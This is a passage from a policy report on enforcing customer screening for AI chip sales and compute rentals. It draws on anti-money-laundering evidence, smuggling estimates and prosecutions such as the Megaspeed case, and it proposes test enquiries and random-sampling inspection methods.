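- members face the same restrictions as countries that refused to join
- the rule mainly targets customers whom the host's own law treats as ordinary businesses
- governments cannot tell what they must do to avoid or end a penalty
- China can supply enough chips, or can threaten a larger loss than the United States can

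It is likely to stay on paper if:

- countries get the reward for passing a law, whether or not anyone enforces it
- the responsible agency lacks the money, staff or legal power to examine customer records
- providers expect to earn more from forbidden customers than they would lose if caught
- officials act only against companies that a foreign government has already named

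## Testing whether the screening is done and whether it works

An assessment has to find out whether a screening law exists, whether companies make the checks, and whether less computing power reaches the customers the law excludes. A government can pass a law that providers ignore, and providers can follow the law while excluded customers get their chips elsewhere. After more than 30 years of anti-money-laundering policy, nearly every country has the laws, but many firms still skip the checks, and nobody has shown that criminals launder less money as a result.

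### Good laws and poor results in banking

FATF found in its April 2022 report on compliance and effectiveness that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 Recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 jurisdictions that assessors had visited were rated low or moderate for how well their banks and other firms prevented money laundering. The gap between laws and results was also wide for company ownership, the part of the standard closest to screening chip buyers. While 52% of countries had adequate laws for identifying beneficial owners, only 9% were getting adequate results.

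Later figures are no better. The Basel Institute on Governance, which compiles FATF's ratings, put average effectiveness at 28% in 2023, down from 30% in 2021. The average may have fallen partly because many of the countries assessed last had weaker systems. Enforcement of the cryptocurrency rules also lags behind the law.

In 2019, FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and that much of the work was box-ticking (quoted in Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*).

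These ratings are still the judgements of officials, who rely heavily on what a country chooses to show them. Somebody has to pose as a customer to find out what firms do when no inspector is present.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested over 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. In 2010 and 2011 they sent these firms more than 7,400 emails asking for shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. FATF's standard requires that officials be able to trace such a company to its real owner, so the firm selling it should ask the customer for proof of identity.

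The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants. Each said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, the usual reasons for forming a company, and asked what it would cost and which documents he had to send. The rest of the email varied. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption. In other versions, his nationality and line of work suggested that he was a corrupt official or might finance terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy. The researchers chose at random which email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

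They counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified identity document, and as partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy. The table gives the results as a percentage of all approaches, along with those of a repeat in 2020 and 2021. (The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.)

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
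| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, about a quarter of the firms that replied asked for proper identification and about a quarter refused the business. The other 48% failed to ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for no documents at all.

It was easier to get a company without showing identification in rich countries than in tax havens. Findley and colleagues measure this with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for identification. It was more than 25 in offshore centres, 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in the OECD countries, whose governments had done most to write the rules. Most American firms ignored the emails, but 274 of the 660 that replied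 asked for no identification. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* reports that in 2012 a firm in Belize asked a radio journalist for his documents, while one in Delaware sold him a company with no questions.

In the randomly varied emails, firms were less likely to answer the customer who looked like a terrorist financier, and less likely to offer him an anonymous company. But overall they reacted little to obvious risks. Telling them about the rules made them no more likely to ask for documents, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the customer offered extra money, far fewer firms demanded certified identification. That is a reason to worry about relying on chip sellers to turn away a customer with $120 million to spend.

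The experiment has limits. A firm that ignored the email may have been suspicious or just busy, and one that made a careless offer might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The second round approached a different set of firms, so the small decline may not be real. Still, ten years of new ownership laws had produced no visible improvement. The researchers point out that many of the new public registers, including the British one, which listed a Mr Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven", did not verify what owners declared.

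Laws did seem to have some effect. When Findley and colleagues compared results from the first round with a database of financial laws, firms tended to be more careful in places with stricter laws. But the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation, and with just 22 jurisdictions on the graph, even that could be chance. Governments had formally complied fairly quickly, but Findley and colleagues argue in their book on the experiment that compliance in practice depends mainly on firms.

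### How much criminal money authorities recover

The New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol tried to measure the results of anti-money-laundering rules in a 2020 article, which called them possibly the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that crime generates about $3 trillion a year and that authorities recover about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Banks and other firms spend about $300 billion a year complying with the rules, roughly a hundred times what authorities recover.

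Each of these numbers is open to question. Nobody knows how much money crime generates, and Pol's total comes from extrapolating an older United Nations estimate. Many countries publish poor figures on confiscation. The cost estimate draws on surveys of compliance staff by a company that sells compliance products. Europol, using data from EU countries for 2010 to 2014, found that they confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds, which is 11 times Pol's share but still leaves criminals with almost 99%.

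A more basic criticism is that recovering money is only one purpose of the rules. Bank records also help the police solve crimes, and some criminals may give up a scheme because they cannot move the proceeds. Pol's ratio leaves out both benefits. Counting them would require knowing how much crime there would be without the rules, but every comparable country has such rules.

Missing chips should be easier to count than laundered dollars, because chips are physical objects with serial numbers and relatively few companies make them.

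### How many chips have gone astray

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, published the best-known early estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in June 2025. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence was mostly indirect.

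The 2026 estimate by Nanos and colleagues is much larger, equivalent to roughly a million H100s in China. It counts everything that has accumulated there, while CNAS counted a single year, so the two figures do not by themselves prove that smuggling grew sevenfold, though they make it hard to argue that diversion is trivial. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Forlini (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*.

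Court cases give a minimum for smuggling that depends less on modelling, although prosecutors still have to prove most of it. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) describes a case involving an alleged $2.5 billion of servers. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, that money would buy about 67,000 chips, nearly half of the CNAS estimate for 2024.

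None of these figures includes rentals to Chinese companies, which were generally legal until November 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). A fall in smuggling could therefore hide a rise in remote access.

### The main prosecutions

Between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). The number could be rising because smuggling has grown or because more investigators are looking for it, so it is a poor measure of whether screening works.

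In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In both cases, the failed check was the export paperwork, in which the exporter itself describes the goods and names the recipient.

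The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a US manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor. The prosecutors say the servers went through a South-East Asian buyer to customers in China, with more than $510 million worth arriving within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

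On 8 December 2026, a new indictment added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant. It alleges that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). All three defendants are charged with conspiring to break export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026). Prosecutors say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. They do not accuse Nvidia (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

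If the allegations are true, two checks failed. The seller's check did not stop sales to a buyer acting for someone else, and two of the accused worked for the seller. US officials then inspected the goods after delivery and did not discover that the real servers were gone, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The failed inspection matters more than a false form because few safeguards remain after an official inspection. Inspectors need to confirm that the machines they are shown are the ones on the invoice.

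### The Megaspeed investigation

The investigation of Megaspeed itself is still open. Its main steps so far are:

- 2024: The Commerce Department starts investigating the company after noticing suspicious activity.
- May 2025: Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: American agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed's premises and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang). The Justice Department then takes over the criminal side.
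- August 2025: Alice Huang leaves the company, according to Megaspeed, which says that its business is lawful.
- November 2026: Singapore's police say they have too little evidence to charge her over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warn her for knowingly playing down her role in the company, and Singapore bars her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Later that month, the United States puts Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.
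- December 2026: The new indictment in New York links Megaspeed to the server case.

Jensen Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia's compliance staff wanted to look inside some boxes during a visit, and that Megaspeed was unwilling to open them. Nvidia then stopped sales. A common rule could treat such a refusal as a failed check, because an inspector can report it without knowing what is in the boxes.

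Accounts differ on when Nvidia decided to halt sales to Megaspeed. The Justice Department puts the decision in June 2025 and Jensen Huang puts it in July, while Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke of a halt in October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026). They may be describing different stages of one process, but the server makers that supply data centres needed to know when they had to stop. A seller should record each refusal the same day and tell its distributors at once.

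The case also raises a conflict of interest. Jensen Huang has said that he had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026, which includes the period of the halt. A company's compliance staff should be able to refuse a customer without the chief executive's approval, for the same reason that private banks do not let a client's own banker approve the account.

### The number of inspectors

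The Bureau of Industry and Security had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, and CNAS noted that one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. These officers check aircraft parts and laboratory equipment as well as chips. The bureau completed around 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, across all types of goods, in its 2023 fiscal year.

Malaysia's government has approved 117 data-centre projects, so one officer visiting one a week would need more than two years to see them all. Agents from Washington can help, as they did at Megaspeed, but they need the host country's permission. It would make more sense for host countries to inspect their own data centres regularly and for foreign assessors to repeat a sample of the inspections.

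### Test enquiries to chip sellers and cloud providers

Assessors could adapt the experiment in Global Shell Games by asking sellers and providers for quotes. They might write to each provider at different times as three invented start-ups: one with local owners, one with a parent in Beijing that appears in the company register, and one with Vietnamese owners and complete paperwork. A provider that follows the specimen rule in this reference would record the second company's parent and ask all three for the same basic documents. Assessors should decide in advance how to score each reply and count non-replies separately, since most firms in the experiment never answered.

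Suppose they contact 200 providers, 80 reply, and 22% of those ask for nothing. The true share among providers that reply to such enquiries is probably between 13% and 31%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a careless industry from a careful one, but not to rank countries that have ten providers each. In a small country, the supervisor can test every provider and deal with each individually.

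The results also show how hard it would be for Orrin Systems, the invented company that failed an American server maker's checks, to find chips elsewhere. If a share p of providers would serve Orrin without asking questions, its chance of finding at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10%, Orrin has a better than even chance after seven attempts and a 90% chance after 22. Cutting p to 4% raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance to 17. A customer who keeps trying will still succeed, so providers also need to tell each other which customers they have refused.

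Assessors can test the screening of small rentals well by email. An order for thousands of chips involves meetings, bank references and perhaps a visit, so assessors would need a properly registered company and a convincing budget to pose as a buyer. The national supervisor should authorise the test and stop it before anyone signs a contract. Researchers have tested companies that sell synthetic DNA in a similar way, with the FBI's approval.

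### Matching sales to installed chips

A test enquiry cannot show whether a seller's past customers still have their chips. To check that, assessors need two lists of serial numbers, one from the companies that sold the chips and one from the data centre that should have them.

Neither list is complete. Bardella (2026) reports in *THE AGENDA* that Teter answered "Every one? No" when asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold. Oreskovic reports that Jensen Huang blamed diversion on Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". If he is right, the server makers and resellers between Nvidia and those customers have to keep the records and pass them on.

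Suppose sellers report delivering 10,000 chips to a data centre and its operator lists 9,600. Repair slips and warehouse records account for 250 of the missing 400. The assessors can then concentrate on the other 150 and check whether any of their serial numbers appear on another operator's list. Chips that the operator lists but no seller reports delivering matter just as much, because they may have come through an unrecorded resale.

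Electricity bills provide a rough check on the operator's list. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 busy chips should draw 14 megawatts. If the operator says they are all rented out and busy but the meter shows 8 megawatts, the operator should explain the difference. A low reading alone is weak evidence, however, because idle chips use much less power.

The time a chip takes to answer a message could also help locate it between visits. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Johor and Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres apart, takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a chip answers a trusted computer in Johor within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that computer. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. A slow answer may only mean a busy network, so it should lead to a visit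 rather than a penalty.

### Random inspection

The operator writes its own list, so inspectors have to check the machines in person, but they can check a random sample. If 5% of the chips on the sellers' list are missing, a chip chosen at random is present with probability 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all present is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A random sample of 59 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the share missing is p, the sample needed for a 95% chance is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

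| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so the method takes little work for very large sites. If inspectors find all 59 chips in the sample, they can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the site's chips are missing. But that could still mean almost 200 missing chips at a site with 4,000, and almost 5,000 at a site with 100,000, far more than the 760 H200s at which the American limit on rentals begins. To have a 95% chance of noticing 760 missing chips out of 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 393.

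The calculation works only if certain conditions hold:

- The inspectors draw the sample from the sellers' records, and the operator learns which chips they want only when they arrive. If the operator chooses, the chance of finding a gap may be zero.
- They choose servers independently. Chips usually come eight to a server, and a thief would take the whole machine. Looking at all 64 chips in eight servers is only as good as looking at eight servers, which has a 34% chance of finding a gap when 5% are missing.
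- They recognise a gap when they see one. If they miss half of them, 59 checks give a 78% chance instead of 95%, and they need 119 to get back to 95%. In the New York case, this was apparently the condition that failed.

Choosing the sites at random matters too. The invented Malaysian provider that considered renting to Orrin would have found the deal worthwhile if its chance of getting caught was below about 15%. Suppose a region has 300 large data centres and inspectors visit 60 a year at random. A site missing 5% of its chips would have a 20% chance of being visited and, if visited, a 95% chance of being caught, or 19% overall. If three inspectors spend four days on each visit, including travel, the programme takes 720 working days a year, or a little over three full-time jobs, plus time to follow up suspicious results.

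Inspectors should also return to sites with warning signs, but still select some inspections at random. Otherwise they will learn only about the kinds of site they already suspect.

Counting chips does not test the screening of people who rent them, because Orrin could be using 4,000 chips that are all where they should be. Inspectors can apply the same arithmetic to customer files. They can pick 59 large accounts at random, trace the owners again from independent records, and compare the results with the provider's records. If they find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5%. If there are only a few large accounts, they can check every one.

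It is harder to know whether the harm has fallen. Governments could repeat the diversion estimates every year with the same method, and track how much more smuggled chips cost in China than the normal price. A rising premium would suggest that smugglers were finding chips harder to get, but it could also mean that Chinese demand had grown. Legal sales of H200s since January 2026 also complicate the comparison.

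### Staff time and lost sales

No one appears to have measured what customer screening costs compute providers. The estimated cost to banks, around $300 billion a year, is a poor guide because banks have billions of customers.

A rough calculation suggests that providers can afford full checks on large accounts. If a full check takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000. A customer at the American limit, renting 760 H100s at $2.50 an hour each, pays about $1.4 million a month, so the check costs about 0.1% of the first month's bill. Even a check ten times as expensive would probably not deter a provider. For a customer who spends $1,000 a month, the same $2,000 would use up the provider's profit for a year or more.

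Sellers probably lose much more from the sales they refuse than they spend on the staff who refuse them. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Teter, Nvidia blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers. If another customer buys the chips, which is likely while they are scarce, the cost to society is smaller than the lost revenue.

Refusing to sell to a whole country costs far more. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and commitments and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter. The main commercial argument for checking individual customers is that it could let a seller keep part of such a market.

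The November rule exempts American companies from the new country licences, so a local provider in Singapore could also lose customers to Amazon while waiting for a licence.

### When providers drop whole groups of customers

Banks found it cheap to reduce their risk by stopping service to entire groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of banking authorities and three-quarters of large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. Between 2011 and 2018, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20%, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

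Charities and migrants suffered as well. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money transfer companies, including one that Somali families relied on to receive money from relatives.

The rules contributed to de-risking, but the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor, since a small account may not earn enough to pay for the checks. De-risking could spread to computing for the same reason. A provider that has to investigate every customer with a link to China might refuse anyone with a Chinese name, or close all its accounts in Indonesia. A university group that lost access this way might never learn why.

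Limiting full checks to large accounts would remove much of the temptation, as would clear protection for providers that check properly but are still deceived. Supervisors should also penalise providers that refuse customers by nationality alone. They can detect this with the innocent Vietnamese start-up from the test enquiries. If providers turn it away in 30 cases out of 100, but turn away an otherwise identical Norwegian company in only five, they are judging customers by nationality instead of screening them.
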